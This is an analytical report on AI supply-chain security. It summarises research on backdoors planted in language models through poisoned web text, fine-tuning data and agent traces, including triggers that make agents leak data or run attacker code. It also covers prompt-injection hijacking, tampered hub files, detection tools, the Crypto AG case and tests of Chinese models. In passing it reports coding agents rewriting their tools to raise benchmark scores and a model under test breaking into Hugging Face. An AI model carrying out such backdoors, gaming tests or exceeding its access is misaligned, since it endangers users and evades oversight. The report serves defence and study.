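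Two further tests gave the same result. In one, the team taught a half-trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training on smaller, selected sets of examples that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. This trigger was more dangerous because it made the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors such as Mercor, so an attacker might be able to plant poisoned examples by taking a job with one.

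The main experiment stopped before the fine-tuning that any commercial model goes through, so it did not show whether the gibberish backdoor would survive in a finished chatbot. In the German test, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents. They also put the poisoned documents straight into the training set. A real attacker would have to publish them where a developer would collect them and get them past the developer's filters. That seems feasible, since earlier research they cite estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.

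### From gibberish to harmful commands

A follow-up a year later, which shares two authors with the first study, answered some of these questions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of poisoned web text. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker can decide later what the program does and change it at any time without touching the model again.

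The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths would occur naturally on some computers at Anthropic, so the attacker would not need to do anything after poisoning the data.

The table gives the share of test requests for which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts:

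| Model size (weights) | Company name in a file location | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Measuring success over 32 attempts favours the attacker, but an agent with many users would encounter the trigger many times. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well on ordinary tests as agents without a backdoor. A backdoor planted in web text can therefore survive later training. The backdoor was more reliable in larger models, although the largest one tested was still tiny compared with a leading commercial model.

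The poison behind these results made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 short documents, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues reduced it to 2,500 documents, the largest agent still responded to the rare string, but on only 1.4% of requests and in a single training run. So 250 documents is a fair estimate of the poison needed to make an unfinished model produce gibberish, but a poor estimate of the amount needed to take control of an agent.

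It is also unclear how many poisoned documents an attack on a commercial model would need. All the models in the follow-up trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. If the share matters, poisoning 0.1% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens would take about 50 million documents of the same length. Half a million might be enough if the number matters, as it did in the earlier experiment. An attacker with a few thousand websites could perhaps publish half a million documents unnoticed, but 50 million would be much harder to hide.

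The attack's success depended heavily on the style of the documents. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and issued the command. Others stated the connection in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine software repair. With the company-name trigger, the prose produced the 92.7% success rate and the imitation conversations only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites the habit a model learns from conversations, but not what it learns from prose, which is more like a fact. Prose is also harder to filter out because it looks like the rest of the web.

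### Poisoning the examples that teach agents

An attacker who can reach the later stages of training needs far fewer examples. Developers teach agents to use tools by training them on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to plant a backdoor through this process. Each backdoor was meant to make the agent send a user's private information to the attacker when a trigger appeared. One set of agents handled customer service for a simulated shop or airline, and the other browsed websites.

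| What the attacker supplies | Customer-service agent leaks data | Web-browsing agent leaks data |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned traces | 97% of tasks, with 100 poisoned traces | 99%, with 454 |
| A backdoored model, which the developer then trains on clean traces | Over 90% | 100% |
| A web page or tool that tricks the agent collecting the traces | 100%, with 200 poisoned traces | 92%, with 1,242 |

The attack on the customer-service agent had a sharp threshold. Forty poisoned traces among 4,000 clean ones had no effect, but with 80 the attack worked about 1% of the time, and with 100 it worked almost always.

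To avoid the expense of using people, developers often have a powerful model carry out tasks and use its traces to train a cheaper one. The method in the last row exploits this practice. Without access to the developer's data, the attacker hides a prompt injection in a web page or a tool's reply. The powerful model follows it, and the resulting trace becomes a training example. Before this training, the cheaper model followed the same injection in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks. Afterwards, it did so nearly every time.

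In the same test, the customer-service agent's success rate rose from 23% to 44%, because most of the traces were good examples of the job. A developer who checked only the agent's performance would have seen only an improvement. The agents were weak, however. Even after training, the web-browsing agent completed only about 16% of its tasks. Larger models were no safer. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned customer-service models of 7 billion to 32 billion weights in the same way, the backdoor worked more than 99% of the time in all of them.

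Attackers can also use benchmarks, the sets of test tasks that developers use to compare models. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes coding agents that rewrite their own tools to get higher scores. When only programs with a data-leaking backdoor could pass a benchmark's hidden tests, the best-scoring agent went on to put the backdoor into 12 of 30 new programs. The agents did not adopt the backdoor by default when the tests allowed it but did not require it. In November 2026 Microsoft's security researchers warned of similar dangers for coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

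### Whether a developer's own training removes a backdoor

Many companies start from somebody else's model. The programming-tool company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the insurer from the earlier example downloaded a model and trained it on its own claims, it might hope the training would remove any backdoor.

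Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that further training on clean data weakens a backdoor but does not reliably remove it. They gave coding models a backdoor that made them send a file of credentials to the attacker when they saw a particular comment in a program's code. At first it worked every time. After fine-tuning on clean examples, it worked 20% of the time in a model with 7 billion weights and 7% of the time in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, then left the rates at 20% and 8%. Clean tasks never contain the trigger, so practising them does not directly correct the model's response to it.

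An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to survive the cleaning. When Zhan and colleagues gave the smaller model some extra training before handing it over, the backdoor still worked 76% of the time after both of the developer's steps. This may help explain why the backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* survived so much better than the ones Zhan and colleagues started with. Boisvert and colleagues had planted those backdoors by poisoning up to half of the training examples. How long a backdoor lasts seems to depend as much on how the attacker planted it as on what the developer does later.

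A crude backdoor may noticeably worsen a model's performance, which gives buyers a chance to avoid it. The 30-billion-weight model solved 34% of a standard set of programming tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor, and only 7% afterwards. A customer who compared it with similar models would probably have rejected it. The other studies planted backdoors without any such loss, so a careful attacker could avoid this problem.

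The attackers in all these studies were researchers. The results are good evidence that poisoning can work, but they do not include a real victim, a financial loss or a customer who stopped using AI. The lack of a known victim is only weakly reassuring, because a model with a successful backdoor would seem normal until the attacker used it.

### Tampered files on model hubs

An attacker can skip the developer's training altogether and upload a bad model to a hub. There are three main places to hide something in it:

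| What the attacker changes | When it takes effect | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the model's files | When somebody loads the model | A malware scanner |
| The chat template | During conversations | Reading the template or comparing it with the original |
| The weights | When the trigger appears | No dependable method |

Hidden code in a model file is ordinary malware. Some older file formats can contain instructions as well as weights, and the computer runs those instructions when it opens the file. The attacker may therefore have the machine's passwords before anyone asks the model a question. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends normal security practices and malware scanning to counter this threat. A customer can also insist on a newer format, such as Safetensors, that stores only numbers and descriptions of them.

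Many models come with a chat template, a short piece of text that arranges the operator's instructions and the user's message in the format the model learned during training. Someone who altered the template could insert an extra instruction into every conversation, or only into conversations about a certain subject. Checking the hash of the weights would not detect the change, because the weights would still be identical to the original developer's. But a template is short enough for a person to read, and replacing it solves the problem.

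Altered weights are the hardest to deal with. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers changed a model to spread false information and uploaded it to Hugging Face. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and a 2024 report of about 100 models on the same site that could run malicious code.

Malicious files appeared on Hugging Face again in November 2026. As with LiteLLM, the number of downloads is a poor guide to the harm, because security companies download suspicious files to study them, and hidden code does nothing until somebody loads the file in a program that will run it. Confirming a victim requires evidence from their computer that the code ran, such as a record of a connection to the attacker's server.

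The hub can be a target too. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face. Anyone who gained control of a hub could replace trusted models with harmful ones, affecting everyone who downloads them. A hash on the same site would offer little protection, because the intruder could change it as well. A signature made with a key the developer keeps elsewhere would be more useful, although *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that signatures and other provenance records do not show that a model behaves safely.

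### Six years of looking for backdoors

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community. It started in 2020 and published its final report, by Reese and colleagues, in January 2026. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and the organisers tested them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen.

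The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical differences between the weights of clean and backdoored models. It is fast and does not require running the model, but it works best when the detector can learn from many known examples of both kinds. It is also much less effective on large models, where a backdoor changes only a tiny part of the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs more computing power but generally did better as models grew. But Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for today's largest language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search.

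Detectors also flagged some clean models. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may learn to identify a cow by the grass, and a detector can mistake this accidental shortcut for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural" trojans. They caused false alarms throughout the programme, although an attacker could exploit some of them just as well as a deliberate backdoor.

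The organisers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In a round on large language models, which included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1. When the organisers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to 0.5. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and weaker backdoors had made little difference in an earlier round on question-answering models. The result is still worrying, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time.

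TrojAI's methods could weaken a backdoor, but nobody could be certain that they had removed it completely. The systems that businesses now most want to use are agents, reasoning models and models with more than seven billion weights, and Reese and colleagues list all three among the subjects that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner for open-weight language models that works without knowing the trigger or the attacker's goal, and without a collection of other models for comparison. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that it exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor.

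The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text, repeating this with 510 settings. A backdoored model will often reproduce some of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out pieces of text that keep recurring and puts each one in front of ordinary requests. If a piece is the trigger, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the request, and its answers become unusually predictable and very different from its normal ones. The scanner combines these signs into a score and lists the most suspicious pieces.

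An approximate trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. One of the test triggers was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which the models read as five tokens. In the smallest model, one of those tokens alone activated the backdoor about half the time. A defender who recovers only part of a trigger may therefore be able to expose the backdoor.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports that it was effective, with a low false-positive rate. The company also lists several limitations. The scanner needs the model's files, so the insurer could not use it on a model it rents. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It has more trouble with a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because there are many ways to do that. Such a backdoor is also one of the more useful ones for an attacker to plant.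 Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor through fine-tuning. The poisoned web text in the experiments by Hu and colleagues entered training much earlier, and a model might not reproduce it as readily.

Triggers that depend on meaning may be even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 short passages that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that passage would not have triggered it. This tested the scanner's starting assumption, not the complete scanner, which prompts the model differently. Still, it suggests that a subject or an attitude leaks less readily than an unusual string of characters. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the defender already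 knew what the backdoor did and only had to find what triggered it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on simple examples but failed on more realistic ones.

A defender might instead try to detect when a backdoor is about to act, without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity did this almost perfectly. It also warns that an attacker who knew about such a detector might be able to train a backdoor to avoid it. TrojAI's researchers tried similar detectors, which scored 0.998 on average when the harmful response came straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come at any later point. The researchers trained these detectors on examples that contained the trigger, which a customer would not have.

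### False alarms

Even a low rate of false alarms can make a detector impractical for a hub. Suppose 100 of a hub's million models have backdoors. A detector that finds 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones would produce 90 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one warning in a hundred would be correct, and someone would have to investigate them all. The same detector would be more useful to the insurer, which might check five models a year and could tolerate rejecting one by mistake.

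Boisvert and colleagues ran into this problem with Watch the Weights, a tool that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then looks for unusual activity when the model runs. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless web tasks, so its warnings carried almost no information. The tool had learned what was normal from data that differed from the agents' real work.

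Screening the training data did not solve the problem either. Four models designed to detect unsafe content each found fewer than 8% of the traces the researchers had poisoned directly. One of them found 69% of the web traces that contained a visible prompt injection, with no false alarms. But removing those would still have left several hundred poisoned traces in the set, and 225 had been enough for the web-browsing backdoor to start working.

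Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect, because a backdoored agent must eventually issue the harmful command, whatever the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues had tried a version of this, using another language model as the judge. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, caught every malicious action by the web-browsing agent and raised no false alarms. With the customer-service agent, it caught no malicious actions and wrongly flagged 89% of the harmless cases. Customer service routinely involves sending names, addresses and card numbers to other systems, so a judge needs information about what each customer asked for to distinguish theft from a legitimate action such as a refund.

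## Crypto AG and Chinese open-weight models: when the supplier is the suspected attacker

In the earlier cases, an outsider had to break into a supplier or tamper with its products, but the supplier itself can also be the attacker. From 1970, the American and West German intelligence services secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, and read messages that its customers thought were secure. Some American officials and analysts worry that China could use its open-weight AI models in a similar way. Tests of those models have found censorship and weak safeguards, but no published test has demonstrated a deliberate backdoor.

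### From a private understanding to secret ownership

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, opened Crypto AG in Switzerland in 1952. He had made his fortune during the Second World War by selling the US Army the rights to a cipher machine, and was a friend of William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history based largely on internal CIA and West German papers that journalists obtained, describes how their friendship led to an unwritten agreement in the 1950s. Hagelin told the Americans about his customers and new designs, and the Americans tried to keep his best machines away from countries whose messages they wanted to read. In 1960 the CIA put the arrangement in writing and paid him $600,000 for lost sales, plus $75,000 a year.

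In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought Crypto AG for 25 million Swiss francs, or about $7 million, and took half each. They hid their ownership behind a Liechtenstein law firm and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper. The German technology company Siemens gave Crypto AG technical advice and was ready to pose as the owner if anybody asked. A few managers knew who owned the company, but most of the staff did not. DW reported that CIA officers later called the operation the "intelligence coup of the century".

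### How to weaken a cipher

A cipher machine uses a secret key to produce a stream of seemingly random ones and zeros, which it combines with the message. The recipient's machine produces the same stream from the same key and removes it. Anyone who can predict the stream can read the message without the key.

Crypto AG's electronic machines produced the stream with shift registers, which are rows of bits. At each step, a register outputs its first bit, moves the others one place to the left and fills the gap with the sum of certain bits, counting 1 + 1 as 0. A four-bit register containing 1001, with a rule that adds the first and last bits, outputs 1 and then contains 0010. Its stream repeats after 15 steps. If the designer adds the first and third bits instead, the stream repeats after six. Both machines work, and a customer who sent a short test message would notice no difference.

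Real machines combined much longer registers, and their weaknesses were harder to see. Peter Jenks, a mathematician at the National Security Agency (NSA), designed a register whose output looked random to outsiders but which the agency could exploit. The NSA still needed computers to break each message. According to Crypto Museum, only one model, a voice encryptor, sent the key along with the message, contrary to a popular story about the machines in general.

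The owners could also vary the product by customer. Some countries received secure versions and others what the agencies called "readable" ones. In the 1960s the CIA and NSA agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would get different advice on using the machines safely.

### What the owners read

Crypto AG supplied about 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to Daily Sabah (2020). At its height, it was the preferred supplier for 80% to 90% of the world cipher equipment market. The NSA also wanted friendly countries such as Italy, Greece and Turkey to have machines whose messages it could read, although the BND objected to selling such machines to allies.

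In 1977 the NSA could read about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and the agencies estimated that without Crypto AG it could have read 29% at most. By 1980 the NSA was reading 96% of the traffic it intercepted from electronic machines that the two services had influenced, but only about 7% from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor that had refused to cooperate. These figures were compiled by the people who ran the operation, who had reason to be proud of it, but the documents appear to be genuine. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, found no reason to doubt the authenticity of the CIA's internal history, although it found errors in the passages about Switzerland.

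Iran was the best source of intelligence. In 1988 the Americans decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, between 80% and 90% of the total. When they invaded Panama the following year, they learned from decrypted messages that its ruler, Manuel Noriega, was hiding in the Vatican's embassy. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020) shows that South American dictatorships used the machines too, and raises the question of how much American officials knew about atrocities in Argentina.

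The operation was cheap as well as productive. Crypto AG had about $20 million in cash by 1980, and the BND spent much of its share of the profits on other operations, so the customers themselves funded the operation that read their messages. This is the clearest known case of a lasting strategic advantage gained through a supplier. It also reverses the four-step argument, because the advantage lasted only as long as customers trusted the machines.

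Crypto AG's owners could not keep the weaknesses in its machines to themselves. During the Falklands War of 1982, Britain read Argentine messages with help from the Dutch Navy, which knew how to break the company's ciphers. From 1993, the Swiss foreign intelligence service also collected the information it needed to break the exported machines' encryption.

### Why customers kept buying

By 1976 Italy and Egypt had discovered that the cipher in one Crypto AG model was poor. When they demanded an explanation, the chief executive placated them, and the company supplied a better cipher, which the NSA could still break with more computing power. In 1979 a Crypto AG engineer who did not know who owned the company found that anyone with just 100 characters of an original message could break its main product. Argentina's navy discovered the flaw a few months later and accepted a replacement that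 the NSA had designed.

After the Falklands War, Argentina accused the company again. Kjell-Ove Widman, a Crypto AG mathematician who worked with the agencies, said the British had broken only an old voice scrambler, and Argentina went on buying the rigged machines. Egypt switched to Mils Electronic in Austria, which was also under Western control. Gretag would have been safer, but the agencies organised smear campaigns to discourage customers from buying its machines.

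The most damaging episode began in March 1992, when Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who seems to have known nothing about the company's owners. The BND paid his $1 million bail, and he returned home in January 1993. He told reporters that the company's machines contained backdoors, and it dismissed him that March. The Swiss federal police examined some of the machines but could not prove his claim. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about the backdoors since the autumn of 1993 and kept this from the country's political leaders. An official investigation that finds no backdoor therefore offers only limited reassurance, particularly if part of the government would benefit from one.

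The affair frightened the BND, which sold its half of Crypto AG to the CIA for $17.1 million in 1994. But the company survived until 2018, and the full story did not come out until February 2020. Better alternatives did more than suspicion to make the company less useful. By the 1980s some governments were building their own machines, and later anyone could use strong ciphers in ordinary software.

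### The case against Chinese models

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and several other Chinese companies publish powerful open-weight models. Remler (2026) makes the case against relying on them in *Red Lines*, a report on China's seven leading developers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He argues that the main risk comes from the political system the developers work in. Rules on AI give the authorities access to training data and to the models' internal numbers. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts", so no Chinese company could easily refuse an order to plant a backdoor.

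The Chinese government therefore has the power to do what the CIA and BND did. A customer would have to judge from the models themselves whether it has used that power.

Remler also answers the objection that an open-weight model can run on the customer's own computers, where it sends nothing to China. He accepts that this prevents the developer from collecting data or altering the service. But a local copy keeps its political slant and its weakness against prompt injection. Code that the model writes for a start-up might later reach a defence contractor, and wide use could give Chinese developers influence over foreign chip designers. The points about political slant and prompt injection are the strongest, because testers can measure both. Dependence is a less immediate danger, since a developer cannot withdraw a file that a customer already has, though it could stop publishing new ones.

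The Crypto AG case supports part of his answer. Its machines did not secretly contact Washington either; the NSA intercepted enciphered messages that customers had sent by radio. Similarly, a model with no internet connection could write flawed software that its owner then installed somewhere an attacker could reach.

### What the American government's tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents the main results. CAISI calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking". A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals.

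| Finding | Likeliest explanation | Who could take advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model followed hijackers' instructions 12 times as often as those using leading American models | Weak safeguards | Anyone who can put text in front of the agent |
| That model answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models | Weak safeguards | Users who want to harm somebody else |
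| DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives | Censorship and political training | The Chinese government, by influencing readers |
| The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model | Lower quality | Nobody in particular |

None of these is a backdoor, because none of them is hidden. A tester can find the political slant by asking about Taiwan. The weakness against hijacking is just as easy to see, and would help a Russian criminal as much as a Chinese spy. That weakness could still be a good reason to reject the model. If the insurer from the earlier example used the model to handle e-mail, a stranger's message could do serious damage, whatever DeepSeek had intended.

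The hijacking gap is also poor evidence of a national plan. In the public competition described earlier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 17 times as often as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, although both companies are American. Developers differ greatly in how much effort they put into preventing hijacking.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how quickly the results can change. Z.ai, the Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released this open-weight model in June 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none worked. When automated software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed-weight American models. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But in ten tests it never refused to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and it answered sensitive biology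 questions more often than American models.

These comparisons mix the effects of a model's training with those of outside filters. CAISI ran the Chinese model on its own servers without any outside filter, but in the security tests it used several rented American models with their companies' usual filters switched on. That is a fair comparison for a customer choosing between the two products as they come, but it is weaker evidence of which developer trained the safer model. The insurer could also add its own filters, and users can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model, wherever it was made.

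CAISI assessed GLM-5.2's capabilities, hacking skills, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but did not search for hidden triggers. Most other government tests have concentrated on what Chinese models can do. CAISI examined the capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a similar study. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking.

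Remler wants the government to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each Chinese release. That would give buyers an early warning about poor safeguards, but researchers who did not know the trigger would have little chance of finding a backdoor in three days. The classified testing programme he also proposes would allow more time.

### Insecure code for Tibet

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported the result that looks most like a backdoor. Its researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and sometimes added political details irrelevant to the task. Without these details, 19% of the programs contained security flaws. When the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27%. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in about 45% of cases, although its written reasoning sometimes included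 a complete plan for the program.

The refusals are censorship. The insecure code is more puzzling, because a particular word lowered its quality without any warning to the user. A government that wanted to spy on Tibetan organisations might well want such behaviour.

But this effect would make a poor deliberate backdoor. In 100 programs, it would add about eight flawed ones to the 19 that would be flawed anyway. An attacker would want the same known flaw to appear reliably, as the NSA's did in Crypto AG's machines, while R1 made assorted mistakes that any hacker might find. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the Party line had taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this had affected the code it wrote for them. That remains a hypothesis, but it fits the small and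 irregular effect better than sabotage does. Under either explanation, a Tibetan charity using the model would be more likely to get flawed software.

### What a buyer of an open-weight model can check

Crypto AG could sell a secure machine to Sweden and a weakened one to Egypt. The developer of an open-weight model gives everyone the same file, and customers can compare hashes to confirm that their copies match. To harm only certain customers, the developer would have to build in a trigger that recognised them, and expect researchers around the world to keep examining the file for years. A company that rents out its model could target one customer more easily, by quietly sending that customer's questions to a different version.

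People who download an open-weight model can also change it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Retraining works better against censorship than against a backdoor, because the people doing it know which questions to test but may not know what triggers a backdoor.

The buyer of a model is worse off than Crypto AG's customers in another respect. A good mathematician could prove that one of the company's ciphers was weak. Nobody can yet do the same for a model, because the available detectors are unreliable and the customer cannot see how the developer trained it. The lack of a proven Chinese backdoor therefore gives a buyer only limited reassurance.

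The Swiss government's experience suggests that access to the design matters more than the supplier's nationality. GPDel concluded that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect the devices and influence their design. It thought such access was possible only with domestic manufacturers and advised against buying encryption abroad. But *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) describes how a second Swiss company, Omnisec, sold insecure devices to the federal government. Officials dealt with the problem once they discovered it.

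### Why a country label misleads

An AI model may come from more than one country. Cursor's Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese model. DeepSeek did the reverse when it took the weights of Meta's Llama, trained them further on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and released the resulting model. A customer who wanted to avoid Chinese AI would have to decide whether the origin of the weights or the later training mattered more.

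A model's lineage is the record of which earlier models and data it came from. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, found that Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research by the American technology company Cisco, which warns that a country label can hide what a model was built from and what behaviour and security risks it inherited.

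Suppose a firm in Ohio retrains a Qwen model to summarise insurance claims and sells it to an insurer under its own name. The insurer's purchasing department sees an American supplier. But the model may still have Qwen's political biases and, as the experiments on retraining showed, any backdoor in Qwen could survive. If researchers later found a backdoor in Qwen, the insurer would not know it was affected unless the Ohio firm had disclosed that its model was based on Qwen.

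Lineage is also an incomplete guide to risk. An insurer can use it to decide where to look for inherited faults, but a model made entirely in America could still have been trained on poisoned web text or come from a developer with a dishonest employee. And influence through distillation is harder to trace, because the new model may contain none of the original's weights.

### The American bans

Congress restricted AI by country and by company in the annual defence law for 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025. Section 1532 prohibits the Pentagon from acquiring or using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or AI under foreign control, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*. The section names DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and also applies to contractors. The defence secretary can grant exceptions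 case by case for research, testing, training and certain national security work, such as counterterrorism. Section 6604 requires the heads of the intelligence agencies to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek from national security systems.

The rules do not require proof of a backdoor. That makes sense for a military network, where a mistake could be disastrous and other good models are available. The exceptions are sensible too, since the government cannot study Chinese models without using them. But retrained models will complicate the ban. A contractor can easily avoid DeepSeek's own website, but it is harder to recognise and classify an American programming tool that uses a retrained Chinese model.

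An ordinary business has less reason to copy the Pentagon. The insurer might reasonably refuse to send customers' medical records to a server in China but still use a Chinese model on its own machines to sort documents, provided it tested the model and kept it away from payments.

Bans can also hit the wrong company. In 2018 a Swedish entrepreneur bought Crypto AG's product range and started a new firm, Crypto International, which played no part in the spying. After the story broke in 2020, Switzerland suspended the new firm's export licence, and by July it was preparing to lay off 83 of its 85 employees. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight body (GPDel) later found the suspension unjustified.

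Suspicion of a supplier can also help its competitors. The agencies behind Crypto AG used it against Gretag, whose machines were among the most secure on the market. CAISI has a duty to promote American leadership in AI as well as to test foreign models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced its DeepSeek results by calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a good reason to read the results separately from the officials' remarks about them, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong. CAISI's favourable findings about GLM-5.2 suggest that its staff report what they see.

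### China's suspicion of Nvidia's chips

China has made a similar accusation against an American supplier. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited proposals in Congress to track the location of exported chips, and claimed that American experts had described tracking and remote shutdown as mature technologies. It published no technical evidence that the H20 could do either. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or "kill switches" and argued that such features would help hackers.

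Crypto AG gives China some reason to worry about American chips, because the American electronics company Motorola helped develop cipher machines for Crypto AG in the 1970s using an NSA design. But that history is no more evidence of a backdoor in the H20 than China's intelligence law is evidence of one in Qwen. A public law requiring chips to report their location would also differ from a secret backdoor, because buyers would know about the requirement and could decide whether to accept it.

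The accusation suited China's own chip makers, such as Huawei, and Beijing's long-standing aim of technological independence, but it could hurt Chinese AI developers, who were already short of chips. Remler quotes Zhipu saying it was "pushing every chip to its limit" just to serve its existing users.

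## Copying frontier models: distillation campaigns and stolen weights

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of building their models partly by copying American ones. In February 2026 the accusations covered three companies and 16 million exchanges with one American model. By September they covered at least seven companies, and Alibaba alone accounted for 151 million exchanges. Most of the accusations concern distillation, which requires only a model's answers. Stealing the weights would require breaking into the developer's machines or recruiting an employee.

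### How one model learns from another

Suppose a developer wants a small, cheap model to answer questions about insurance claims. The developer sends thousands of questions to a larger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. After discarding the bad ones, it trains the small model, called the student, to predict each answer one token at a time.

The student assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then calculates a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "excluded" and the student had given that word a 20% chance, the penalty is 1.61. The program adjusts the student's weights to make the word more likely. If its probability rose to 50%, the penalty would fall to 0.69. After training on enough of the teacher's answers, the student writes much as the teacher would, even on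 questions the teacher never answered.

A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. An outsider usually sees only the finished text, so its student learns less from each answer.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small public example of distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 72 billion weights. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to developers short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

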